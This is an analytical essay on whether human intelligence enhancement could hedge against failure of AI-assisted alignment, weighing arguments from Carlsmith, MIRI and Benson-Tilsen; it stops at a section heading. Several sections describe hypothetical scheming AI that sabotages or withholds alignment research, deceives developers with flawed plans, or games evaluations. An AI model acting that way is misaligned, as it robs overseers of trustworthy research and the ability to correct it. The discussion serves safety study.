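# Human intelligence enhancement as a hedge against failure of AI-assisted alignment

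## AI-assisted alignment, human enhancement and what a hedge requires

Human intelligence enhancement, which its advocates also call human intelligence amplification, means raising people's problem-solving ability by biological or neural means, such as selecting embryos based on their genes. The leading plan for making very capable AI safe is to have AI systems do much of the safety research. Some AI safety researchers propose human enhancement as a fallback if that plan fails, because people with more ability than anyone alive today might solve the problems that the AI systems did not. Whether the fallback is worth funding depends on how the plan fails and how many years remain afterwards.

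### The alignment problem and the plan to automate it

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when it is more capable than they are, which is the hard part. Developers train a modern system on examples and reward the outputs they like, rather than specifying its aims directly, and hope that the resulting behaviour carries over to situations that never came up in training. They can catch most failures by checking the system's work while it is weaker than they are, but once it is stronger, they may be unable to tell good work from work that only looks good. If they make a mistake with a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best human experts in almost every field, nobody may be able to correct it.

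Executives at the leading AI companies do not claim to have solved this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats uncertainty about alignment as a reason to avoid "recursive self-improvement" without human oversight. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems.

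AI-assisted alignment means using AI systems to do a large part of the research needed to align more capable AI systems. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives speed as the main reason to do this despite the uncertainty about AI itself. AI systems already help to build their successors, and better successors help more. If safety research is left to human researchers, who are slow and few, it falls further behind with each generation of AI. The remedy is to use AI for safety research as well.

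Critics of the plan suspect that researchers turn to AI because they sense that they and their colleagues are not up to the problem themselves. *Why would making humans smarter help?* makes this claim. It is a page in the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues for shutting down frontier AI development. Both explanations can be true, and the second matters for enhancement because someone who thinks human researchers are not clever enough could try to make people cleverer instead of building cleverer machines.

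By late 2026 AI was doing a great deal of research inside the companies that build it, but safety took a small part of the effort. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that an AI that leads makes more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction the research takes, while one that collaborates leaves those to people. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, the figure had been 1% in March, AI collaborated on more than 90% of the research work, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of it. The estimate rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In November,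 an outside assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, put the pace of capability gains at roughly double the earlier rate, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in a sample week in July, and 12% of the computing for research that AI itself carried out. Both figures understate safety work, because Anthropic counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work. Even so, the 26% is good evidence that AI can lead research but much weaker evidence that it can lead alignment research.

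### What enhancement would have to produce

Advocates of enhancement as a fallback are not interested in most of the things that make people think a little better. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* dismisses sleep, stimulants, brain training and note-taking software as too weak. It supports eliminating lead poisoning, but notes that this would do little to raise the upper limit of human ability, which is what the argument is about.

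The target in the *Overview* is many people seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability, which is an IQ of about 205 at 15 points per standard deviation. On a bell curve, roughly one person in a trillion is that far above the mean. Perhaps a hundred billion people have ever lived, so there has probably never been one. No test can measure ability at that level, and the number is best read as "well past the most gifted person on record". Yudkowsky and Soares set a vaguer and probably lower target of people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann.

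There are five main routes:

- Embryo selection means choosing among IVF embryos by genetic scores, without changing their DNA.
- Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the change passes on to descendants.
- Adult brain editing would deliver the same kinds of genetic change to the brain cells of a grown person, with what Benson-Tilsen considers an optimistic ceiling of two or three standard deviations.
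- Brain interfaces would use electrodes to link parts of one brain, or two people's brains, but present implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections where a large effect would probably need more than a million.
- Brain emulation would scan a human brain and run it as software, which could then think faster and exist in many copies.

Benson-Tilsen favors changing the germline, the cells that pass DNA to the next generation. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, and existing scores explain a little over 12% of the variation in IQ between people. The correlation between score and IQ is the square root of that, about 0.35, which the *Overview* rounds down to a third. If laboratory methods could assemble a genome whose score was ten standard deviations above average, the expected gain in IQ would be a third of ten, or 3.3 standard deviations, which is about 50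 points.

That would be an enormous change in a person, but it is less than half the distance to seven. Better scores or unusually able parents would have to supply much of the rest. The calculation also assumes that a relationship measured among ordinary people holds for genomes far outside the range of any that have existed, which nobody has tested. Benson-Tilsen says the main bottleneck is giving an engineered cell the right epigenomic state (the chemical marks on DNA that an embryo needs to develop normally), which remains unsolved.

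### A hedge is different from a second attempt

A hedge is an investment that pays off when the main plan fails. Fire insurance is a hedge against losing a house to fire, but a second wooden house next door is not, however good it is, because the same fire could destroy both.

Suppose the main plan works in 60 out of 100 equally likely futures. A funder can add one of three side projects, each of which would work in 20 of the 100. Judged alone, the projects look equally good, but they differ in which 20 futures they would work in.

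| Side project | Works alongside the main plan | Works where the main plan fails | Futures that end well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the same things as the main plan | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Unconnected to the main plan | 12 | 8 | 68 |
| Works only where the main plan fails | 0 | 20 | 80 |

If the main plan works with probability *p*, and the side project works with probability *q* given that the main plan has failed, the chance of a good outcome is *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*. The formula uses *q*, which is 0, 0.2 and 0.5 in the three rows, rather than the side project's overall success rate.

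A second laboratory that runs the same plan on a similar model belongs near the top row. If the first laboratory's AI turns out to be deceptive, the second one's probably is too, since similar training produced both. (Work that makes the main plan itself likelier to succeed is worth paying for, but it raises *p* and is no hedge.)

Enhancement seems to belong lower down. It relies on genetics and cell biology, and a deceptive AI would not make a polygenic score less accurate. Enhanced people would also start out with human motives. Carlsmith sees this as the attraction of "enhanced human labor", because it might bring human-like values by default, whereas using an AI that does research requires solving at least part of the alignment problem first.

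The two approaches are not fully separate, though. Carlsmith supports using AI labour to develop enhancement faster, and Yudkowsky and Soares allow that AI aimed narrowly at biotechnology might help. To the extent that enhancement can't arrive in time without AI, it depends on the technology it is supposed to insure against. Benson-Tilsen raises a further problem with brain emulation, which is that partial success could itself be a major and dangerous advance in AI.

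### Three conditions

For this particular hedge to pay, three things have to be true together:

1. AI-assisted alignment fails, or nobody uses it.
2. Enough time remains, before anyone builds superhuman AI, for enhancement to produce working researchers.
3. Enhanced people can do what others could not.

Time is the most obvious obstacle to this hedge. With genetic methods that begin with an embryo, two decades or more would pass between a person's birth and their first research. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* that OpenAI hopes to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, when a child conceived at the end of 2026 would be six or seven months old. Yudkowsky and Soares, who advocate enhancement, write that it cannot run alongside an AI race, and that a large number of enhanced researchers would need years or decades to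 work on alignment itself.

Multiplying separate estimates of the chance that the main plan fails and the chance of having enough time is also a mistake. Slow AI progress leaves room for enhancement, but it also gives ordinary researchers longer to make AI-assisted alignment work, so most futures with plenty of time may not need the hedge. If 30 of the 100 futures in the earlier example leave enough time, and time has no bearing on the main plan's success, then 12 of the 40 failures leave enough time. If the main plan works in 24 of those 30 futures, only 6 of the failures do. These numbers are invented and are not evidence about the real odds, but they show how treating the two chances as independent can make a hedge look twice as good as it is.

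The third condition can fail in two opposite ways. Alignment might be easy enough for ordinary people to solve given the extra years, in which case enhancement would add little. Carlsmith lists a large amount of ordinary human labour, made possible by a long enough wait, among the alternatives to automation. Or the problem might be so hard that a gain of seven standard deviations would not help either. Enhancement matters between these extremes, where the obstacle is the quality of the best thinking available and more labour would not overcome it. "Others" must also include machines, because AI that is useless for some kind of research when a funder pays for a genetics laboratory may be excellent at it by the time the first enhanced child is old enough to read.

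If enhanced people make the difference in a third of those 6 futures, the hedge prevents catastrophe in 2 of the original 100. Reducing the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points would be worth a great deal, but the share of a safety budget it could justify depends on its cost and on what else the money could buy.

### Three worlds

How well the conditions hold depends on why AI-assisted alignment fails or goes unused. From here on, a "world" means a possible course of events, classified by the main reason for that outcome, and three such worlds matter.

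**AI untrusted.** In this world, AI systems can do alignment research, but their developers cannot rely on the results. The gravest reason would be scheming, in which an AI strategically pursues a goal that it hides from its developers. A scheming system might slip errors into its alignment research or hold back good work it could have done. Even without proof of scheming, a suspicion that developers could not dispel would be enough to stop them from using their AI researchers. Carlsmith points out that a scheming AI might hamper work in some fields and not in others, and it could go on helping with capability research, where a test score shows whether the work succeeded. Human enhancement needs time, and mistrust alone does not provide it, because capability research can continue until someone decides to stop it.

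**AI weak at conceptual work.** In this scenario, AI systems are honest enough but lack skill at conceptual research, which is judged mainly by argument because neither experiment nor formal proof can settle it. An example would be deciding whether a safety case for a system that nobody has yet built is sound. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, draw a similar distinction in practice. They gave their AI researchers failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), because public benchmarks can show whether a fix worked without relying on a fallible human's judgment. They contrast these with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. This scenario suits the case for human enhancement best, since Benson-Tilsen expects the decisive obstacles to be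 philosophical problems too hard for anyone now alive. But nothing in it slows AI progress, so systems that are poor at philosophy and excellent at engineering would keep getting more capable while the conceptual questions stayed open.

**AI restricted.** In the remaining scenario, AI-assisted alignment goes unused or stays weak because governments or companies hold AI back. The strong form is a pause, meaning an enforced halt or tight limit on the development of more capable AI. This is the only scenario in which the cause that limits AI-assisted alignment also gives human enhancement the time it needs, provided that the same governments don't restrict biotechnology too.

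The restrictions that company leaders discussed in late 2026 were much milder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, called for slower capability gains so that risk prevention could keep up, though he expected that progress would still seem fast. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that laboratories adopt common limits, defined partly by how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan replied in December by publishing Anthropic's data and discussing the measure's drawbacks. Under schemes like these, laboratories would still use AI for alignment research and would have somewhat longer to do it. The extra time would help the main plan but do little for enhancement unless the slowdown lasted for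 decades.

One world can also change into another. A laboratory that caught its best model sabotaging safety research would be in the first world, with capable AI already built and very little time. If the discovery frightened governments into a lasting ban, the situation would change from the first world to the third.

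## Joe Carlsmith's plan to automate alignment research and the ways it can fail

Carlsmith published his essay on automating alignment research in April 2025. He has since joined Anthropic, one of the companies that would carry out such a plan, though he writes in a personal capacity. The essay groups the plan's possible failures by cause, which is useful for judging human enhancement because enhanced people would help with some causes but not others.

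### The alignment MVP and the two other paths

The plan aims first for an "alignment MVP", an AI well short of superintelligence that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. The idea comes from Jan Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). MVP stands for "minimum viable product", a business term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. People could read the AI's work as it appeared and step in only when they found a problem.

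Carlsmith compares three paths to an aligned superintelligence:

- **Humans only.** People do all the core research themselves.
- **Alignment MVP.** People, with help from weaker AI, build a safe expert-level AI researcher, which then does much of the remaining work.
- **Enhanced human labour.** People with more ability than anyone has now, or software emulations of human brains, do what ordinary experts cannot.

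Carlsmith prefers the MVP path to the humans-only path, and part of his case is close to a proof. If unaided people could work out how to build an aligned superintelligence, they could also build an alignment MVP, because the superintelligence would itself do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. And if human labour were enough to finish the job, it would still be enough with a lot of equally good machine labour added. So the MVP path is feasible whenever the humans-only path is. The reverse doesn't follow, because people might be able to build the MVP but need its help with the rest.

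I think this argument is valid, but it proves less than it seems to.

The argument shows that an MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, but it could be just as hard. An MVP is only useful if people can build it sooner, and Carlsmith expects they can because he judges that weaker AI is much easier to make safe. A critic could reply that the hard part is getting any capable AI to pursue the goals its developers intend, in which case people would have to solve nearly the whole problem before they could trust their first automated researcher. Carlsmith answers that superintelligence will bring many difficulties that expert-level AI does not. The argument also leaves out a danger of the MVP path, which is that people would be building capable systems before anyone knows how to trust them.

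Carlsmith's argument also implies that if people can't build a safe expert-level AI however long they try, they can't build an aligned superintelligence unaided either, so giving ordinary researchers more time won't help. In that case, he sees two options: never building superintelligence, or getting access to enhanced human labour. He supports "suitably ethical and cautious" work on enhancement. Even partly automating alignment research would be useful, because it could produce evidence that the problem is this hard and so persuade governments to allow time for enhancement.

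The main attraction of enhanced researchers is that they have human motives, but human motives don't guarantee safety. In an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith suggests that people are comfortable with one another's motives largely because society limits what each person can do. History offers little evidence that people turn down power when they can probably seize it. He adds that humans may be reasonably nice but aren't especially "corrigible", meaning willing to let others correct them or shut them down. Enhanced people with the same opportunities as an advanced AI might therefore be dangerous too.

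### When people cannot evaluate the research

Much of the essay concerns AI that is capable and isn't scheming, but whose research people can't judge well enough. Developers make an AI better at a task by telling good attempts from bad ones. If they can't, the AI may learn to flatter their biases or cheat on their tests, or they may not know how to interpret its results.

How hard it is to evaluate research depends on the kind of research. Some work improves a single number, such as how accurately a model predicts text, and anyone can see whether the number went up. Ordinary science is harder to judge, but experiments and proofs expose many mistakes. Conceptual research has neither check, and Carlsmith thinks humanity has a weak record of evaluating it. AI assistants could help evaluators by breaking a question into parts or by debating it in front of them. He suspects these methods have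 limits, since a large team of average gig workers probably still could not assess new research in string theory.

Carlsmith's solution is to automate the experimental research first, then use it to improve the methods for judging the rest of alignment research. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the AI's help. They could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps readers find them.

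The experimental half of this looks more plausible now than it did in 2025. Automated researchers at Anthropic developed a method for reducing alignment failures that kept working on a model 4.5 times larger. The other half is in dispute. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that even automated researchers that aren't scheming could produce "compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments", because alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay gave the example of asking an AI what a paper is missing. A reader can usually check a gap the AI points out, but not its claim that nothing is missing.

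Enhanced people would make better judges where the limit is the judges' ability, but they would still be guessing where nobody has the evidence to settle a question. They would also do research of their own, and ordinary people would have to decide whether to believe it, much as they would with research done by AI. But Carlsmith notes that people often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research, and such evidence is harder to get about an AI.

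### When the AI schemes

Evaluation has to be stricter if the AI doing the research is scheming. Carlsmith compares checking a scheming AI's work to checking the work of an employee who wants the company to fail, which calls for much more suspicion than if the employee merely wanted a good performance review. Even good evaluation isn't enough, because a scheming AI can hold back research that people would have recognised as good.

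In April 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, and he hoped that the first expert-level AI researchers would be similar enough not to scheme either. If they did scheme, developers could try to detect and prevent it. As a last resort, developers could extract research from a scheming AI under tight controls, which he says "should scare us". Extraction would work better for experimental research than for conceptual research. He asks whether a team of Einsteins could have led physics astray while other physicists watched for sabotage, and he thinks experiments and mathematics would have limited them far more than verbal argument could.

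Enhanced human researchers could do alignment research in place of AIs that might be scheming, so the work wouldn't depend on detecting scheming first. But someone would have to hold back AI capability research until those researchers were ready.

AI might still help create enhanced humans, so enhancement would still depend on it to some extent. But Carlsmith expects work in many other fields to be easier to check than conceptual alignment research, so sabotage there would be harder to hide. He also grants that alignment research requires an AI to think about more dangerous subjects, such as human psychology and computer security, than a narrow science does. A possibly scheming AI is therefore less worrying as an assistant in a genetics laboratory than on an alignment team.

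### When data, effort or time runs out

The remaining practical failures are more mundane. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train an AI on and few experts to grade its attempts. Companies might not do the tedious engineering that automation requires, or they might build an alignment MVP too late or give it too little computing power. Carlsmith says he has no "fancy" responses to these problems, and that people have to do the work and make the time.

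Enhanced people could supply some expert examples, but training more ordinary experts would be much quicker. Enhanced people also wouldn't make a company spend more on safety. Biological enhancement wouldn't help with a shortage of time, because it takes longer than automating alignment research.

### When expert-level research is not enough

The most pessimistic possibility is that no amount of research at the level of top human experts would solve alignment. In Carlsmith's version, bootstrapping would also fail, where expert-level AI researchers build somewhat better ones, which then build even better ones. This possibility is the strongest case for enhancement, though he points out that anyone who believes it has to explain why enhanced people would do better.

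The more promising argument for enhancing human intelligence concerns trust, since automated researchers would be far faster and more numerous than enhanced people. Each time automated researchers build a more capable successor, they have to align it, and bootstrapping stops as soon as they can't. Enhanced people might become more capable without that step, by keeping human motives as their intelligence rises. This would work only if those motives survive the enhancement and enhancement can make people capable enough to solve alignment.

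Carlsmith also considers the possibility that AI never becomes capable of expert-level alignment research. He expects that any AI able to take control from humans could do such research, and notes that a rogue AI would eventually need to solve alignment for itself. A commenter disagreed, suggesting that a million fast-thinking AIs with Stalin's talents might be better at seizing power than at alignment research. Carlsmith replied that such a stage was possible but not his central case.

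The table applies the same test to each failure.

| Why the plan fails | Would enhanced people help? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes dangerous before it can do expert-level alignment research | Yes | A pause lasts until they are working, and AI doesn't acquire the skill first |
| People can't evaluate the research | Probably | The judges lack ability, rather than evidence, and there is time to wait |
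| AI schemes | Yes, by replacing it | Capability research stops for long enough |
| Too little data | Slightly | Only they could provide the missing examples |
| Too little effort or investment | No | None |
| Too little time | No, if the enhancement is biological | Fast brain emulation might help |
| Expert-level research can't solve the problem | Yes, and perhaps nothing else would | Greater ability is enough, and a pause lasts long enough to use it |

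Every row with a clear "yes" requires a long wait. The failures also aren't equally likely. Carlsmith says the practical shortages worry him more directly than the possibility that alignment research is too hard to automate in principle, or that AI will selectively sabotage it. If he's right, enhancement helps least with the most likely failures.

### Capabilities may be easier to automate

One commenter argued that capabilities research might be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. Developers can ultimately measure capability by objective results, such as revenue or chip and electricity production, but must rely on fallible human judgment to evaluate alignment. They can also recover from a failed attempt to make AI more capable, but perhaps not from a failed attempt to align it.

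Carlsmith's partial answer is that bad evaluation also slows capabilities research, and that companies that want AI to do biology or business strategy have strong commercial reasons to improve it. But he recognises that those improvements could come too late, or could depend on more powerful AI that is more likely to scheme. Another commenter doubted that companies would need better evaluation. The commenter argued that an owner could tell an AI to make a billion dollars and reward it a year after the money arrived, without understanding how it did so. That method could automate much of the economy, and it would provide no warning before an AI took over.

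In his reply to the original objection, Carlsmith largely agreed. He called it very possible that capabilities research is easier to automate than alignment research, and said that laws and norms restraining AI development would probably have an important role. The main plan could therefore easily fail by falling behind capabilities research and running out of time. In that case, enhanced people would be useful only if governments or companies also slowed capabilities research.

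### A long pause or a fast brain emulation

Carlsmith's essay ends with the alternatives to automating alignment research. Alignment might turn out to be easy, or AI progress might be slow, but no one controls either. The two options people could choose are a sustained global pause and a rapid, AI-assisted effort to emulate human brains. In a talk at Anthropic the same month, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he says of the alternatives that "all of these sound rough to me".

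Carlsmith's doubts about a pause are mostly about how long it could last. In a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he expects biological enhancement to need more than a decade, because scientists have to develop the method and create the enhanced people, who then have to do the research at the speed of a biological brain. He thinks a large coalition of countries could probably enforce a pause for a few years, and perhaps decently longer, by controlling AI chips. Improvements in algorithms are much harder to control, because a small group can work on them in secret.

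Carlsmith illustrates this with an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a group with a tenth of the computing power of a paused leader would catch up in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth in about four and a half. Over a generational lag of 20 years, 30 halvings would reduce the computing power required by a factor of about a billion. He expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause. If each halving took 32 months instead, the factor would be about 180, and a determined group could still plausibly hide the computing power it needed.

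Waiting is also risky. Carlsmith uses a rough figure of 0.1% a year, or about 2% over 20 years, for the risk of an existential catastrophe (one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future) from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If an aligned superintelligence would have removed those risks, a 20-year pause for enhancement has to reduce the danger from AI by more than about 2 percentage points to be worthwhile. It may well do so, but enhancement itself contributes nothing until the enhanced people start work.

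Brain emulation isn't limited by the speed of biology, so it might need a shorter pause. But Carlsmith believes the technology is still far off, and that even with AI's help it would probably take longer to develop than capable automated alignment researchers, because it depends on slow physical experiments. Developing it would also require a lot of AI labour and computing power, so the rules of the pause would have to permit both.

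These are good reasons not to rely on either alternative, and Carlsmith concludes that people should try extremely hard to make automated alignment research work. The reasons don't rule out enhancement as a hedge, but Carlsmith also expects that switching to enhanced human labour would either take too long or eventually require alignment research on real AI systems anyway. In the second case, the enhanced researchers would face the same problems of testing and trust, though they would be better able to solve them.

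## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal to stop AI and enhance humans

Carlsmith would rely on enhanced human labour only if automating alignment research failed. By contrast, leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, prefer enhancing human intelligence to asking an AI to solve alignment. They want governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI first.

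### How the proposal developed

MIRI began by trying to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI, because its founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, according to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024). Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. It started a new research programme in 2017, but in December 2020 Soares wrote that it had "largely failed".

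In March 2023 Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs in a *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wrote that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its abilities at the time, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. In an interview the next day he said that a sane planet would shut AI down and work on human intelligence enhancement, with an exception for AI trained only on biology. But he called enhancement one "Hail Mary pass" (a desperate long throw in American football) among several, and doubted that genetically engineered people would have time to grow up.

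Yudkowsky (2023) also made a stronger claim in *I no longer believe that this civilization as it stands*, writing that even 30 to 50 years of hard work would not produce a solution without intelligence augmentation first, because present institutions can't tell whether alignment work is "real or bogus". On this view, a long pause alone wouldn't make up for a lack of ability.

The 2024 update made an international halt the institute's main objective and discussed enhancement only in footnotes. According to one, Yudkowsky and Soares both think humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability and should leave it to smarter successors. Their colleagues varied in how hopeful they were about alignment research. Another footnote gives Soares's argument that regulators would struggle to recognise when AI development had become safe to resume. He thinks they could largely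 avoid that judgment if researchers worked on brain emulation or cognitive enhancement instead, because the risks would be far lower and success much easier to recognise.

The online companion to the 2025 book has the fullest version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Present researchers can't tell a real solution to alignment from one that only looks real.
2. An AI able to solve the problem would already be dangerous.
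3. Humans already have human motives, so making them smarter doesn't create the same problem.
4. People somewhat beyond Einstein or von Neumann might know when they are right.

### Can researchers recognise a solution?

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment researchers to alchemists. Believing you have found a way to turn lead into gold ought to feel different from knowing nuclear physics, but the alchemists reliably fooled themselves. People usually survive such mistakes, and scientists learn from them, but people might not survive a mistake with superintelligence.

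A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much poor judgment could matter. Suppose 10 out of every 1,000 proposed solutions are right, and reviewers accept all 10 along with a tenth of the 990 wrong ones. Only 9% of the 109 accepted proposals would be right. If reviewers accepted only 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the accepted proposals would be right. If researchers also produced ten times as many correct proposals per 1,000, the figure would rise to 92%. Smarter people might both propose more correct solutions and catch more flaws, though an 8% chance of a fatal mistake would still be terrible.

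The claim that nobody can reliably judge solutions today has some support. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that researchers disagree about whether recent good signs are real. In it, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he expects many things to break down once models are far beyond human ability. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, likewise told Reed (2026) that he expects a "phase shift" as models pass human intelligence. If they're right, a method's success on today's models may be weak evidence that it will work on later ones.

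But ordinary people may still be able to learn to judge. MIRI's leaders recognised within about three years, without enhancement, that their own research programme wasn't working, although noticing a failure is easier than confirming a success. A commenter on the 2024 update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists similarly spent decades looking for the ether, which they assumed carried light, before Einstein's special relativity made it unnecessary. The commenter thought that unenhanced people might solve alignment within ten years if more of them tried different ideas. This is a serious objection to Yudkowsky's claim about 30 to 50 years, because a small field's lack of progress isn't much evidence about what a larger and more varied one could do.

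### Would an AI that could solve alignment be dangerous?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that solving alignment requires understanding intelligence far better than scientists have managed to in 70 years. They write in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* that an AI that could do this would be smart enough to be strategic and deceptive. Developers who caught it proposing a flawed plan still couldn't make it propose a good one. If they kept rejecting plans until they received one with no visible flaw, that plan might still be flawed but too complicated for them to tell.

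The argument is weakest where it moves from "could deceive" to "would deceive". An AI that does alignment research might have dangerous abilities but no motivation to use them against its developers, which is what Carlsmith hopes for in the first expert-level systems. The argument also works best against an AI that solves the whole alignment problem at once. Weaker systems might each solve a small part that people can check, and Anthropic's automated researchers have already reduced some measurable alignment failures in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that measurable failures were never the hard part. The disagreement depends on whether the hard part can also be divided into pieces that people can check, which nobody knows yet.

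### Would enhanced people keep human motives?

Yudkowsky and Soares describe humans as "pre-aligned". Enhanced people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, whereas an AI trained to sound human may work very differently inside. Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, argued that Einstein and a "village idiot" differ very little in brain design. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein perhaps has a few minor genetic differences. If so, small biological changes could greatly increase ability while leaving most of the mind as it was.

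The argument is weaker for larger enhancements. In the 2023 interview, Yudkowsky warned that people who breed for one trait end up changing others, and that pushing niceness beyond the human range would have strange effects. Pushing intelligence that far could have similar effects. He and Soares make their claim about "modestly smarter humans" and want enhancement to proceed slowly, but Benson-Tilsen's target of seven standard deviations is more than a modest increase.

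Commenters on the forum LessWrong discussed value drift, meaning a change in people's values as they become more intelligent, in a thread titled *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*. One worried that very intelligent people might reason their way to new values, decide that nobody else could understand them, and resort to deception. The founder of a gene-editing company saw a greater danger in ordinary manipulation, because smarter people are better at getting what they want and manipulating others is a common way to get it. Editing might reduce sociopathic tendencies, but the genes behind personality interact in complicated ways, so researchers would need larger samples to identify them.

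MIRI's early mistake was to assume that greater intelligence would make machines more moral. If it doesn't, there is little reason to expect it to make people more moral, which supports Carlsmith's warning that human motives don't guarantee safety.

### Would they know when they were right?

Einstein worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks made its effects obvious. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence that a scientist can sometimes find the right answer without a long series of failures. They suggest that people a step or two beyond Einstein in ability might notice when they were rationalizing, and might stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. Such people would still make plenty of mistakes, but wouldn't be systematically overconfident in unfamiliar fields.

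This is the weakest part of the argument. Isaac Newton spent decades on alchemy, so even his ability didn't protect him from the mistake that Yudkowsky and Soares use as their example. Einstein spent much of his last 30 years on a unified theory of physics that never worked. It would be a guess to say that both men fell just short of the necessary level. The examples show that greater ability produces better ideas, but they are much weaker evidence that it also produces better judgment of those ideas.

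A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay *HIA and X-risk part 2* similarly argued that strategic judgment may depend surprisingly little on intelligence, since millions of people have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them are doing anything about the risk from AI. Benson-Tilsen replied that he still expected enhancement to be very valuable, but that the point also made it important to influence other traits, for example through good parenting. In the LessWrong discussion, another commenter suggested changing how organisations work and what people believe as an easier remedy for overconfidence, one that could be tried without waiting a generation.

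A less convincing objection in the same discussion is that a person with an IQ of 200 could never control a machine with an IQ of 2,000. Someone pointed out in reply that the person would only need to design a machine whose motives made control unnecessary. But they would still have to get the design right, and ordinary people would have to be willing to let them build it.

### A hedge or the second half of a plan

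Yudkowsky and Soares say that it is very uncertain whether enhancement would work, and that it is "not a plan for how not to die in 2028 or 2032". They want the AI race to stop first because they don't think enhancement can run alongside it. They currently think enhancement is the most promising thing to do after a shutdown, but they want humanity to try several approaches that don't rely on AI. They will also work with people who oppose enhancement but support the shutdown.

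In MIRI's plan, human enhancement follows a halt to AI development, so the less likely a lasting halt is, the less enhancement can add, however good the biology is. This helps to explain why MIRI works mainly on the halt. Its governance team published a draft international agreement in November 2025, and MIRI (2026) describes widespread calls for such an agreement. MIRI's updates from autumn 2026 include a memo on Chinese statements about AI governance and a news service about AI, but enhancement is not among the main items.

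The same work can still be a hedge for a funder who expects AI-assisted alignment to succeed. It helps if that plan fails and a halt follows, perhaps because the failure frightened governments. It is a poor hedge against a failure that nobody notices, or one that companies notice and ignore. The gene-editing founder said it would be unfortunate to get a pause and have no plan for using it, which is a good reason to start before any halt exists.

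### Would smarter people lower the risk at all?

All of this assumes that more intelligent people would make the world safer. Benson-Tilsen, who works on enhancement, examines this assumption in two essays. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he gives his reasons for thinking that human intelligence amplification (HIA) reduces existential risk from AI. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he looks for reasons he might be wrong, including many he doesn't believe. Both essays assume that superhuman AI would kill everyone unless someone solved alignment first.

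Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument is the "reversal test", which comes from work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He thinks making many people less intelligent would not reduce the risk. It would also be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence happened to be the safest. If less intelligence is worse and the present level isn't the best, then more intelligence is probably better.

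Someone who fears fast AI progress can reject the first answer, because a less intelligent humanity might take much longer to invent superhuman AI, or never manage it. Benson-Tilsen also replies to the second answer in part 2. Laws, customs and institutions have adapted to people's present level of intelligence, so that level could be safer than a higher one. A sudden change might leave regulators unable to cope.

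His better argument is that good outcomes require more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but helping the patient requires knowing where and how to cut. Similarly, building an AI that benefits humanity is harder than building one that causes havoc, and people who want a good outcome may not get to learn from failure. Extra intelligence should therefore help the people trying to prevent a disaster more than those who might cause one.

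He also gives social reasons. Millions of geniuses could cure diseases and create wealth, which would weaken the case for building a dangerous AI to do the same things. Smarter AI researchers might also see the danger sooner and stop, and less gifted colleagues would find it harder to dismiss their warnings. These effects are possible, but companies would still want AI if it were cheaper than a genius and available much sooner.

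### The objection that enhanced people would build AI faster

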